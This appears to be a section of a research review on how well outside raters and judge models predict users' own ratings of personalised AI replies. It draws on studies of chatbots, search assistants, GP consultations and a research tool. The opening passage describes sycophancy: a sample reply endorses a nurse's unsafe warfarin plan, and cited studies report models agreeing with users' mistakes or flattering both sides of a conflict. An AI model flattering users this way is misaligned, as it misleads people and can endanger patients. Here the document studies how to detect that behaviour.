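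This defence works for warmth, and for agreement when the user is right. It applies less well to agreement with a mistake, because few people who ask for advice want to be misled. Ibrahim and colleagues also found a drawback that users might not consider when rating a conversation. After three weeks, people who used the agreeable AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

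### Scoring style and content separately

The nurse's five-level rubric mixes style with content, because a reply at the top level must both match her knowledge and include everything she needs to act. An evaluator concerned about sycophancy should score style and content separately.

Suppose she writes that a patient on warfarin had an INR of 2.4 yesterday, which is in his target range, and started co-trimoxazole today. She thinks the next test can wait for his routine check in two weeks. The assistant might give either of these replies:

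- **Reply A:** "That sounds right. At 2.4 he's comfortably in range, so the routine INR is fine. Watch for haematuria or melaena in the meantime."
- **Reply B:** "I wouldn't wait two weeks. The 2.4 predates the co-trimoxazole, which can push his INR up within days. Ask the prescriber about an early repeat or another antibiotic, and watch for haematuria or melaena."

Both use clinical terms for blood in the urine and black stools from internal bleeding, and neither explains what an INR is.

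| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| **Style suits a nurse (1–5)** | 5 | 5 |
| **Warns that the INR may rise within days** | No | Yes |
| **Suggests an early test or another antibiotic** | No | Yes |
| **Verdict on her plan** | Endorses it | Rejects it |

She might well give Reply A the higher self-rating, since it uses her language and defers to her judgement. A single rubric score for Reply A, such as 3, would not show that its style is excellent but its advice is unsafe. Scoring the content requires someone who knows about warfarin, or a checklist written by such a person.

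These scores show that Reply A is wrong, but they don't show whether the nurse's opinion caused the error. To find out, the evaluator can send the same facts without her opinion, then with the opposite opinion, generating several replies each time. If the assistant recommends an early test except when she says she would rather wait, it is following her opinion. Information about the user can still properly change the content. For example, a patient asking the same question should be told whom to contact. Naveed and Fain report a related check, in which a model is given the same conflict from each side in turn. The ordinary GPT-5.4-mini told each side that it was not at fault in 24.6% of 1,591 conflicts.

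The content score should not penalise a reply simply for agreeing with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a judge model first assess whether the user's claim was valid, then whether the reply should have challenged it. Its judgments matched human experts' on about 93% of 99 test cases.

The wording of a rubric can also reintroduce the users' bias. When the same researchers asked a model to write a rubric for supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, the rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". They then trained a small model on pairs of rubrics, one promoting a value such as supportiveness and the other its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind and 36.9% with the second. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, so the gap doesn't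 show how common the problem is. But a rubric that awards points for "respecting the nurse's expertise" could easily give Reply A a 5.

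## The same conversations rated by participants and by outside observers

Outside raters can use a checklist to identify a reply that endorses a dangerous plan, but they often have to score things that are less clear-cut. Having users and outside raters score the same conversations is the most direct way to test whether the raters' scores can replace the users'. Researchers have done this with chatbots, search assistants and family doctors. They didn't ask about personalisation as such, but they asked about closely related things, such as empathy, satisfaction and whether a doctor listened.

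### Role-played conversations with four chatbots

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) started from 1,920 existing conversations with four chatbots from 2020 and 2021, all far weaker than current assistants. Each participant had acted out an assigned emotion and situation in a six-turn conversation. Half of the 480 situations were positive and half negative. Participants had then rated the chatbot on politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and making sense, and given it an overall rating on a three-point scale.

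In October 2023, the researchers paid crowdworkers to read the conversations and answer the same questions, with three readers per conversation. They rejected a quarter of the submitted assignments for suspicious completion times or contradictory answers to reversed items.

The remaining readers still barely agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating. Svikhnushina and Pu suggest that the task is subjective, but the readers may also have rushed. Each of the 720 accepted assignments covered eight conversations and took an average of 7.6 minutes, which is less than a minute to read each conversation and answer all the questions about it.

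Some patterns in the participants' ratings were also missing from the readers' scores. The table gives each effect's F statistic, which compares the variation the effect explains with the variation left over. A value near 1 means no detectable effect.

| Effect on ratings | Participants | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Which chatbot it was** | 257.9 | 85.1 |
| **Positive or negative situation** | 43.2 | 0.9 |
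| **Chatbot differences that depend on the situation** | 9.8 | 1.4 |

All three effects were significant for participants, but only the effect of chatbot was significant for readers. Noise alone does not easily explain this. The readers' F for chatbots was about a third of the participants'. If noise had weakened the other effects in proportion, the F for the type of situation would still have been about 15, which is highly significant. Participants were evidently responding to something that readers missed or did not share. The chatbots may have handled sad situations differently from happy ones, or participants may have carried the mood of their role into their ratings.

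### Single conversations and whole systems

Svikhnushina and Pu also had GPT-4 score the conversations, then compared both sets of outside scores with the participants' ratings.

| Correlation with participants' ratings | Human readers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Single conversations, rank correlation** | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| **Whole systems, Pearson's correlation** | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| **Whole systems, rank correlation** | 0.61 | 0.83 |

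An invented example shows how the same readers' agreement with participants can be only about 0.3 for conversations but nearly 1 for systems. Four chatbots each hold four conversations, and a participant and a reader rate each conversation from 1 to 7.

| Chatbot | Participants' ratings | Reader's scores for the same conversations | Average of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5, 3, 3 | 5, 3, 5, 3 | 4 |
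| **B** | 6, 6, 4, 4 | 6, 4, 6, 4 | 5 |
| **C** | 6, 6, 4, 4 | 6, 4, 6, 4 | 5 |
| **D** | 7, 7, 5, 5 | 7, 5, 7, 5 | 6 |

Across the four chatbot averages, the correlation is exactly 1. Across the 16 conversations it is 0.33, and all of that comes from differences between chatbots. Within any one chatbot the correlation is 0, so the reader's scores can't be used to tell which of its users were satisfied. Averaging cancels out the differences between conversations with the same chatbot. In the real study, each average covered hundreds of conversations, so these differences cancelled out almost completely.

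The reader in this example would be a good guide to which chatbot to release, but couldn't tell whether chatbot B suited a particular user. The real readers were slightly better at this, but a correlation of 0.32 reduces the typical error in guessing a participant's rating by only about 5% compared with guessing the average every time.

Average ratings can hide opposite effects on different users, which matters more for personalisation than for general quality. Suppose an update makes an assistant leave out definitions for everyone, which raises experienced nurses' ratings by a point and lowers trainees' by a point. If there are equal numbers of each, the average rating stays the same. An outside panel could reproduce that average exactly without anyone noticing that the update had helped half the users and harmed the rest.

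The 0.97 is also less impressive than it looks. The reported p-values fit eight data points, so the researchers apparently counted each chatbot twice, once for positive situations and once for negative ones. The readers' rank correlation of 0.61 was not significant (p = 0.11). The gap between the two coefficients suggests that readers could tell good chatbots from bad ones but ranked closely matched ones differently than participants did. Two versions of the same modern assistant would probably be closely matched.

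GPT-4 may have beaten the readers mainly by being more consistent. If 0.11 is roughly the reliability of one reader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.27 for the average of three. An unlimited panel of similar readers would then correlate with participants at about 0.32 / √0.27, or 0.62, close to GPT-4's 0.58. GPT-4 may also have had more guidance. Its instructions came from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting* (2023), whose prompt for other sets of conversations contained five scored examples and explained how much each quality counted towards the overall impression. In any case, rating general quality is a different task from predicting users' ratings of personalised output.

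The role-playing probably affected the results too. Someone pretending to have lost a job has no real worries about rent and no history with the employer, so she knows little that a reader of the conversation does not. Real users know much more than their readers, so their ratings could differ from observers' ratings by more than this study suggests.

### People with questions of their own

*ConvSearch* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by studying people who wanted real answers. Over 45 days, 51 students and university staff put their own questions to 25 people acting as search assistants. Users rated their satisfaction with each reply and with the whole conversation from 0 to 4. A 2024 revision added a comparison in which nine annotators, in groups of three, rated conversations while trying to put themselves in the user's position.

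Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations in which the user's and the annotators' ratings differed by at least two grades. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them, mostly because of the length of the replies.

| Why the user was less satisfied | Conversations |
|---|---|
| **Replies too short to be useful** | 8 |
| **Replies too long** | 3 |
| **Replies barely relevant** | 2 |
| **Replies one-sided** | 2 |
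| **Replies slow to arrive** | 2 |
| **Aggressive tone, outdated information, poor organisation or no clarifying question** | 1 each |
| **No reason given** | 8 |

The annotators could see how long a reply was but not how much detail this user wanted on this question. This is discouraging for outside ratings of personalisation, because length is one of the easiest things for an assistant to adapt. In one of the other four conversations, the user made the same criticisms as the annotators but gave a high rating, so at least one large gap in ratings came from leniency rather than from a different view of the reply.

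The researchers then tried to settle the annotators' disagreements in stages. Agreement on whole conversations, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, began at −0.13. It rose to 0.18 after the researchers told the annotators that they disagreed, to 0.40 after the annotators saw each other's ratings, and to 0.96 after they talked with each other.

Revision and discussion led the annotators to a shared opinion but brought their ratings hardly any closer to the users'. They could not learn from each other what the user had wanted. At every stage, their combined rating exactly matched the user's in only 31–38% of conversations. Chu and colleagues also checked how often the annotators correctly identified which of two conversations the same user had rated higher, which removes differences in how generously users rate. They were right about 71–77% of the time before any revision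 and 71–72% of the time after the discussion.

The starting figures probably make the annotators look worse than they were. A negative kappa is hard to reconcile with the finding that in over 85% of conversations at least two of the three gave the same grade and the third was no more than one grade away. The kappas seem to cover only conversations on which the annotators first disagreed, and the same may be true of the 31–38%. When all three independently gave the same grade, it matched the user's in 62% of cases, or 91% if "satisfied" and "highly satisfied" count as one. Independent agreement among outsiders is therefore a fairly good guide to whether a user was broadly satisfied, and a much better one than agreement reached through discussion.

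### Patients and trained clinical raters

Outside observers might do better with training and a detailed scale. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, compared patients' scores with those of four doctors experienced in teaching communication skills. The doctors also attended a two-hour session on the scale, led by a co-author of the teaching guide it was based on.

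The researchers filmed consultations at 13 general practices in England. Immediately afterwards, patients rated the doctor from "very poor" to "very good" on seven items, such as "Listening to you", and the researchers converted these ratings to a score from 0 to 100. Nationally, 94% of patients choose one of the top two answers for every item, so the researchers recruited practices with low survey scores. They then selected the 28 consultations with the lowest patient scores and another 28 at random from those where every answer was at least "good".

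All four raters scored every film on the Global Consultation Rating Scale, which covers 12 areas, including exploring the problem, developing rapport and sharing decisions. Totals ran from 0 to 10. In *Discussions about physical activity in general practice*, another study that used the scale, raters gave each area 0 for "not done or poor", 1 for "adequate" or 2 for "good". Those labels are much less detailed than the nurse's rubric, but with the 12 areas every rater was at least looking for the same things.

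The four raters' average score had a reliability of 0.77, but its correlation with patients' scores was only 0.29 (p = 0.054). Most of the disagreement between raters and patients was about consultations that the raters thought were poor.

| Raters' scores | Patient score below 75 | Patient score of 75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Lowest third** | 11 | 8 |
| **Middle third** | 4 | 15 |
| **Highest third** | 3 | 15 |

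Patients usually gave high scores when raters did, but when raters scored communication as poor, patients' scores ranged from poor to very good. A low patient score was a fairly good sign of a problem, but a high one did not rule a problem out. High scores would be even less informative in ordinary practice, because the researchers had picked the consultations that patients liked least.

Burt and colleagues also simulated what happens when several patients rate each doctor. The correlation between patients' scores and doctors' communication skill was weak with one patient per doctor, but rose to 0.97 with 30. As in the chatbot example, averaging cancels out the differences between patients, leaving those between doctors. They assumed that better communication raises the lowest score a patient might give, so the simulation illustrates the effect of averaging but is not further evidence that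 patients recognise good communication.

### What patients mean by "good"

Some of the patients who liked poorly rated consultations may have noticed the faults and not said so. For *Investigating the meaning of 'good' or 'very good' patient evaluations of care* (Burt, Newbould and colleagues, 2017), researchers interviewed 50 patients while showing them the film of their own consultation. Two doctors who did not know the questionnaire answers then classified what the patients had said about each item.

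| Questionnaire answer | Positive comments | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Very good"** | 84.6% | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| **"Good"** | 41.9% | 39.2% | 18.9% |

One patient who had given a favourable answer told the interviewer, "She wasn't very caring and she wasn't concerned about it at all." None of the 50 had ticked "poor" or "very poor" for anything. The interviews took place up to four weeks later, so some patients may have changed their minds after watching the film or finding out how their treatment went. But other research cited in the 2016 paper also suggests patients make excuses for poor care, partly because they depend on the people who provide it.

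Users of a search assistant have less reason to be polite, which may be why they usually gave the lower rating when they and the annotators disagreed widely. A nurse rating an AI assistant is probably more like these users than like a patient, although she could still answer "good" when she feels lukewarm about a reply. Asking her what she would change about the reply is a simple way to find out.

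### What training improved

Comparing the studies of chatbots with those of doctors gives a rough idea of the effect of training and a common scale. The corrected correlations account for noise in the outside raters' scores but not in the participants' own.

| | Untrained readers, chatbots | Trained raters, consultations |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters per conversation** | 3 | 4 |
| **Reliability of one rater** | about 0.11 | 0.46 |
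| **Reliability of their average** | about 0.27 | 0.77 |
| **Correlation with participants** | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| **Correlation corrected for raters' noise** | about 0.6 | 0.33 |

The trained clinical raters were far more consistent than the chatbot readers, but their ratings agreed no better with the participants' own. Noise explains much of the low correlation for the chatbot readers but almost none of it for the clinical raters, whose correlation with participants would have been only 0.33 even if they had been perfectly reliable.

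This comparison is rough. Differences in leniency between raters count as disagreement in alpha but do not affect the reliability figure for the clinical raters. More than a third of the patients gave a perfect score, which left little room for their ratings to rise with the raters' scores. With only 56 consultations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0 and about 0.5.

Burt and colleagues point out that the clinical raters knew nothing of a patient's history with the doctor or the practice, and that the same explanation can work differently for patients who understand more or less about health. The raters also scored how well the doctor followed good practice, while patients reported how the consultation had been for them, a difference that better anchors would not have removed.

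Actors who play patients also lack that history, so they might agree with experts more closely than real patients do. In *How to assess communication skills?*, a study of 135 filmed consultations by medical students, the actors' overall scores correlated with expert ratings at 0.40. This is higher than the 0.29 for real patients, but the difference could easily be chance.

Training is more clearly useful for finding specific behaviour that untrained people overlook. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Clinically trained raters first recorded whether each of nine behaviours was present in the replies, then rated its strength from 1 to 4 against written descriptions. These two steps separate failing to notice a behaviour from misjudging its strength.

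When both trained raters found that a reply endorsed the writer's own view of events, a majority vote of lay raters identified the endorsement in only 60% of cases. This kind of endorsement was also at issue in the GPT-4o episode. Ratings from two judge models using the rubric agreed substantially with those of the trained raters. The lay raters had not written the posts, so the result shows how training helps outsiders notice endorsement, but not whether the writers would have noticed it themselves.

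*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) comes closer to comparing rubric scores with users' perceptions. The researchers built three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot with different levels of empathy, and a judge model scored 237 of the conversations on an empathy rubric. The version designed to be most empathetic scored higher overall than the standard one, but the researchers conclude that users may struggle to tell the levels apart. A rubric can therefore detect a designed difference that users do not report.

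### Predicting what another person wanted

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison. Eleven Americans, speaking as themselves, held 200 conversations with unnamed language models on assigned topics such as money and friendship. Afterwards, they answered yes-or-no questions about what the model had done in each reply and what they would have preferred it to do. They also compared the reply with a revised version and with one they had written themselves.

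In a pilot, three outsiders tried to predict the participants' answers for seven of the conversations. They correctly predicted 74–81% of the yes-or-no preferences. They identified which of two replies the participant preferred 50–72% of the time, and the least accurate outsider did no better than guessing. Seven conversations are too few to say how accurate outsiders are in general, but the range suggests that accuracy depends a great deal on who the outsider is.

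Lubrano and colleagues gave the same task to 11 language models for all 200 conversations. Every model was 3 to 8 percentage points better at identifying what the original model had done than what the participant had wanted. The best model picked the preferred reply 65% of the time. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found a similar limit when outsiders labelled the emotions in other people's posts. Their agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, and models agreed with the writers more than human annotators did on most emotions.

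Lubrano and colleagues gave the models each participant's mood before the conversation and the results of questionnaires on personality and mental health, but for most models the overall score did not improve. General facts about a person may be the wrong kind of information. The users of the search assistant wanted a longer or shorter answer to a particular question, and a personality test would not reveal that. An evaluator could instead ask the nurse to write down, before she sees the reply, what she needs to know and how long she has to read it, and give the raters that note along with her profile.

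## Judge models asked to predict users' ratings of personalised research reports

Personality questionnaires barely helped the language models in AttuneBench predict what people wanted. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) gave judge models information closer to the task, such as the papers a researcher had chosen to represent her interests. They asked the judges to predict which outputs of a personalised research tool she would like. None of the four judges did better than always guessing "liked", although the tool had scored very well in tests with invented users and a judge model.

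### How MyScholarQA works

The tool, MyScholarQA, is a deep research system, meaning that it searches for scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. It personalises the report in three steps:

1. The researcher picks some papers. A language model uses them to write a profile of her, with statements about what she knows, how she does research, how she writes, whom she writes for and what she believes. Each statement cites passages from the papers, and she can edit it or switch it off.
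2. She asks a question, and the system proposes actions that would change the report, such as adding a section on metrics. Some actions draw on her profile and others only on the question. She chooses which to keep and can edit them.
3. The system turns the question and the chosen actions into search terms, retrieves papers, groups them into sections and writes the report. It highlights the text that relates to each action.

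She can therefore correct a misunderstanding before it reaches the report, and an evaluator can see which step went wrong.

### Strong results without real users

Balepur and colleagues first tested the tool in the usual way for their field. They had searched the 2025 proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, for titles containing "personalization" or "personalized", and found 31 papers that introduced a new method or evaluation. All 31 tested their systems on stored data, and 17 or 18 used judge models (Balepur and colleagues give both counts). Ten checked that their judge was reliable. Only two asked real users to try the system, one with eight people and the other with 1,233.

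For their own test, the researchers invented users by grouping conference papers by first author, and paired these users with research questions to make 291 test cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge. The ranges in the table cover the four language models the researchers tried for proposing actions.

| What the judge model checked | Result |
|---|---|
| **Profile statements are consistent with the papers they cite** | 97.1% |
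| **Personalised actions match the profile better than generic ones** | 91.3–94.7% |
| **Personalised actions do not conflict with the question** | 72.3–84.1% |
| **Generic actions do not conflict with the question** | 89.2–93.5% |
| **The report carries out the actions** | 83.2% |

MyScholarQA also beat five other research systems on three of five measures of report quality. To check the judge, one of the researchers scored samples of outputs without seeing the judge's scores, and agreed with it 82–97% of the time on the yes-or-no measures the team had designed.

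The judge read a profile and chose which of two lists of actions matched it better, when one of the lists had been written from that profile. The win rate of over 90% for personalised actions is therefore good evidence that they were adapted to the profile, but hardly any evidence that they suited the user. In a pilot, five students liked personalised and generic actions about equally often, around 60% of the time. All five preferred MyScholarQA's reports to generic ones, but they had chosen the actions themselves, so they may have been responding to that control as much as to the profile.

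### What real researchers disliked

The main user study involved 21 computer scientists who already used deep research tools. Each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute interview, and thought aloud while reviewing a profile, proposed actions and finished reports. Together they made 1,044 judgements and were satisfied in 73% of them. One of the researchers read all the judgements and sorted the complaints by type. A second checked 60 of them and agreed with 90%.

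The table shows the nine most common faults. Each percentage is a share of the faults in that kind of output, not of all the outputs of that kind. For example, 43.8% of the faults users found in actions were that the action was too narrow.

| Output | Fault | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Profile** | Uses terms or details that do not fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| **Profile** | Applies something true of some papers to the user in general | 17.9% |
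| **Profile** | Presents a convention of the field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| **Profile** | Draws a false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| **Action** | Is too narrow and would leave out useful information | 43.8% |
| **Action** | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| **Report** | Is too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| **Report** | Presents the content in a style or format the user did not want | 25.3% |
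| **Report** | Ignores part of what an action required | 22.8% |

The earlier tests missed some of these faults because of how the researchers had defined success. The accuracy check counted a profile statement as correct unless it contradicted the cited papers, so "You enumerate contributions" would pass, although it is true of nearly everyone in the field. A cited paper counted as relevant if it supported any part of a statement, which made overgeneralising easy to miss. When writing profiles, the model was also asked to explain how the user differed from most other researchers, which probably encouraged false contrasts.

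The invented users were also unrealistic because each had written all the papers in her set. Participants could also bring papers that inspired them or that they wished they had written, and a profile based on such papers could easily credit them with expertise they lacked. Describing a user too strongly, for instance as a "deep expert", was a separate and less common fault, making up 7.1% of the faults in profiles.

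Overly narrow actions show most clearly how adaptation and fit can conflict. If an assistant offered to limit the nurse's answer to patients recovering from surgery, a judge comparing the offer with her profile would probably approve, even though the narrower answer might exclude the patient she was asking about.

Balepur and colleagues write that their earlier measures detected none of the nine faults. That is slightly too strong for one fault, actions that stray from the question, because the judge had already found that personalised actions conflicted with the question more often than generic ones did. The researchers had noticed this and went ahead partly to find out whether users would mind.

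### Could a judge model have predicted the complaints?

A judge might have missed these faults only because nobody had told it to look for them. The researchers therefore built a separate test for each of the nine faults. They paired every output that a user had disliked because of that fault with two outputs that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one as similar as possible in style.

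The judge received a definition of the fault, six examples and material the user had seen. It had to predict whether the user was satisfied, which the instructions defined as wanting no changes, however minor. Users liked two thirds of the outputs, so always answering "satisfied" would be right 67% of the time. None of the four judge models significantly beat that baseline on any fault. Giving them fewer examples, or leaving out the definition and just asking whether the user would be satisfied, did not solve the problem.

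A judge can fail this test and still be useful. Suppose it assesses 90 outputs, 30 of which the user disliked:

| | Judge predicts "disliked" | Judge predicts "liked" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User disliked** | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| **User liked** | 21 | 39 | 60 |

The judge is right about 60 of the 90, or 67%, the same as always guessing "liked". But it finds 21 of the 30 faults, whereas that strategy would find none. Its kappa is 0.32, compared with 0 for the constant guess. An evaluator who showed users only the 42 outputs the judge flagged would catch 70% of the faults with less than half the work. Balepur and colleagues report accuracy, which cannot distinguish this judge from one that always guesses "liked".

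The test sets were also small. The published percentages imply 18 to 43 disliked outputs for each fault, and therefore about 54 to 129 outputs in each set. The researchers applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. If it covered all 36 combinations of judge and fault, a judge would have needed about 87% accuracy on the smallest set, and 80% on the largest, to beat the baseline significantly. A judge with 75% accuracy would usually have failed to do so. Small samples probably don't fully explain the results, because the researchers describe the judges as worse than the baseline, not just too close to it to tell apart.

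Some judges may have lacked information they needed. In the published instructions for predicting satisfaction with a report, the judge gets the question, the action and the report, but not the user's profile or papers. It could detect a vague report, but had little basis for predicting how much detail a particular researcher wanted. All four judges were also off-the-shelf models. Balepur and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data from real users might do better, and newer models might too. The study covers only one tool, used by people in one field.

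### When the user's rating is the right answer

The prediction test counts the user's rating as correct by definition. That is reasonable for a question such as whether the user wanted bullet points, but participants did not rate the same outputs again later, so it is unclear how often they would have given the same ratings.

Balepur and colleagues warn that user studies are not "perfect, final fixes" either. What people ask a tool to do depends on what they think it can do. One participant avoided complex actions until they felt the system "understood the basics", and distrust of the system's abilities accounted for 13.5% of the faults in actions. Such a rejection reflects the user's expectations, and the action might have been good. The highlighting could also mislead people. When the system highlighted nothing for an action, some assumed that the report contained nothing about it, although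 the system might have failed to mark the text.

Participants also had to guess how useful the reports would be. Several expected to save time, but a single interview could not show whether they would. The researchers recommend longer studies and measures such as time taken and citations clicked. They suggest using judge models only for cheap checks of basic quality, such as whether citations support the claims, and using interviews to find what those checks miss.

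### Predicting preferences from a persona

Doubts about whether judge models can predict an individual's preferences predate MyScholarQA. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave four language models a persona, a description of a real person that typically included details such as age, education and religion. The models chose which of two responses belonged to that person or suited them better. The researchers compared these choices with the person's own answers. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

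| Dataset | What the model had to identify | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal Reddit** | The text that fitted the person's known attributes | 94.6% |
| **PRISM** | The chatbot reply the person preferred | 72.8% |
| **OpinionQA** | The person's answer to a survey question | 63.5% |
| **Empathetic Conversations** | The person's response to a news article | 59.1% |

GPT-4 averaged 72.5%, and two of the other three models were close behind at 70–71%. The Reddit task inflates even this modest average. Dong and colleagues point out that the task hardly involves personal preferences, because one text openly reflects the persona and the other does not. Without it, GPT-4 averages 65%.

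The PRISM result may have little to do with personalisation either. GPT-4's accuracy was still about 73% when the persona gave only the user's religion. The researchers explain that one of the two replies was often plainly better, whoever was reading. On the opinion survey, the same cut lowered accuracy from 63% to 59%, so the rest of the persona added only about four or five percentage points.

Dong and colleagues blame much of the problem on personas that lack relevant facts. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, is little help in predicting what she likes to drink. They therefore asked each model to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, and looked separately at predictions rated at least 80. GPT-4 was right in about 90% of these cases on PRISM and 80% on the opinion survey.

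However, GPT-4 was highly certain about only 12% of its predictions on PRISM and 16% on the survey, and some of the PRISM cases were probably those where one reply was obviously better. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on the survey when it was certain, and Command R+ was certain about only two of its 3,015 survey predictions. An evaluator who keeps only the confident predictions may get a more accurate judge, but will have no predictions for most users' replies, including many on which preferences differ most.

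The researchers also asked outside people to predict 300 of the survey answers from the same personas. A majority vote of three people was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. When certain, GPT-4 was right in 38 of 48 cases (79%) and the people in 30 of 42 (71%). This difference could easily be chance, and the model and the people were certain about different sets of cases, so it is weak support for Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the model surpassed humans on high-certainty cases. The similar overall scores are better evidence, and they suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the persona and that replacing the judge model with an outside rater would not have helped.

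A judge can learn more from a person's earlier decisions. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who chose between two chatbot replies or said they had no preference. When the recommended model was given eight of an annotator's past judgements and her spoken reasons for them, its accuracy in predicting her judgements of which reply was less harmful rose from 48.2% to 58.1%. For judgements of which was more helpful, it rose from 50.0% to 55.8%. An annotator's own examples worked better than someone else's, so the models were learning something about the individual.

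The method did not significantly beat always guessing each annotator's most common answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models predicted that annotator's choice correctly 36–37% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from picking one of the three options at random. The annotators were rating other people's conversations, so the study did not test how well the method predicts users' ratings of replies written for them.

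### Five judges that agreed with one another

Without ratings from users, it is risky to trust several judge models just because they agree, as *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) shows. In the study, 94 people rated GPT-5's responses to 90 scenarios involving private information, such as drafting an email from someone's notes. At least five people rated each response for helpfulness and for how well it protected privacy. Five judge models answered the same questions five times each.

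The judges agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha 0.78), and each was even more consistent with itself (0.88–0.98). Alpha among the people was only 0.36. The next table shows how closely the judges' scores followed the people's average rating of each response. The last column gives a Spearman–Brown estimate of how closely one more person's ratings would have followed that average, assuming that the alpha of 0.36 applies to both kinds of question.

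| Rank correlation with people's average ratings | Single judge models | All judge models averaged | One more person (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness** | 0.24–0.34 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| **Privacy** | 0.07–0.68 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Every judge probably predicted helpfulness ratings less well than another person would have, although people rated 87% of the responses as helpful, which left little variation to predict. Three of the five judges correlated with the average privacy rating at 0.60 or more, and may have predicted it better than another person would. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that judge models cannot accurately estimate people's perceptions is therefore fairer for helpfulness than for privacy, at least for average ratings.

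Individual ratings are harder to predict. In 95% of scenarios, the five people who rated a response gave differing answers when asked whether it respected their own privacy preferences, so no single score could match them all. The judges also could not tell the raters apart, because their instructions described the scenario but not the rater. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), which surveyed 677 people and tested 13 models, similarly concludes that capturing a general notion of privacy can be very different from representing individual opinions. Adding facts about each person may not be enough. *PrivacySIM* (2026) added such facts and still recommends studies with real users, partly because people's stated attitudes to privacy did not always predict what they did.

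Judge models can be wrong even when they all agree. In one scenario, Emily asks John for job-hunting tips, and the model replying for John writes about a friend's upcoming interview instead. Four of the five people noticed that this did not answer her, but all five judge models rated the response helpful in all 25 runs.

Judges' scores can agree because they reflect what users value or because they contain the same errors. Suppose 20% of the variance in each judge's scores reflects what users value, 60% reflects a bias that all the judges share, such as a bias towards fluent replies, and 20% is the judge's own random error. Any two judges' scores will then correlate at 0.80, since they share 80% of their variance. But each judge's scores will correlate with what users value at only √0.20, or 0.45. Averaging the scores of five judges raises this to just 0.49, because averaging doesn't remove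 the shared bias.

The real judges behaved similarly. Averaging all five gave a correlation of 0.33 for helpfulness, no better than the best single judge, and for privacy the average did worse than GPT-5 alone (0.59 against 0.68). Models trained on similar text in similar ways can easily acquire the same biases. For instance, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that several models reward explicit mentions of the user when judging personalisation.

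Agreement with outside raters is better evidence, but it doesn't measure agreement with users. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that its judge matched the majority vote of nine computer science graduate students in 90% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.80. The students read another person's profile and chose the reply that was more personalised and useful for that person. The judge for MyScholarQA had also agreed closely with one of its designers, but 21 users then found faults that neither had checked for.

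To check a judge for the nurse's assistant, an evaluator would need nurses to rate replies to their own questions, and would have to leave some of those nurses out of the examples given to the judge. The judge should then predict ratings more accurately than two simple guesses, the most common rating overall and each nurse's own most common rating. Asking the nurses to rate a few replies again a week later would show how consistent their ratings are, and so how far any judge could improve on those guesses.

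## Personalised and generic replies compared by outside raters and judge models

The judge models in the privacy study agreed with one another much more than with people. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, which Lechen Zhang, Jiarui Liu and Tal August published in June 2026, found a similar pattern for personalisation and examined the reasons. Its human judges were three outside raters hired through the recruitment site Prolific, not the users whose conversations the researchers analysed, so the study provides no direct evidence about users' self-ratings.

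The researchers divided personalisation into three steps: extracting facts about a user from earlier conversations, deciding which facts matter for a new prompt, and writing the reply.

### Errors in the extracted facts

The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. The researchers grouped them by internet address, so one "user" may occasionally be several people. Llama-3.3-70B listed lasting facts about each user, such as that they were a Java developer, and the annotators judged whether each fact made sense given the conversation.

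The share of facts that annotators doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones from three existing benchmarks. GPT-5.4 then sorted the 1,225 problem facts by cause. Just over half were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Another 16% came from treating the content of a task as information about the user, as when a user who asked for a fictional cover letter was recorded as having five years of marketing experience.

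These errors also affect scoring. If a profile wrongly describes someone as a marketing veteran, a rater who relies on it will reward a reply written for one. Checking the facts first reduces the errors. The researchers trained a small model on the annotators' judgements and sent the facts it flagged back for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

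### Which facts matter for a prompt

For the second step, the researchers paired 47 of the real users with 41 prompts from LIMA, a collection of training examples. The users had not asked these questions, so the study has no record of what an actual asker wanted. The three annotators and five language models each labelled 3,973 combinations of a fact and a prompt by whether the fact was relevant to the prompt.

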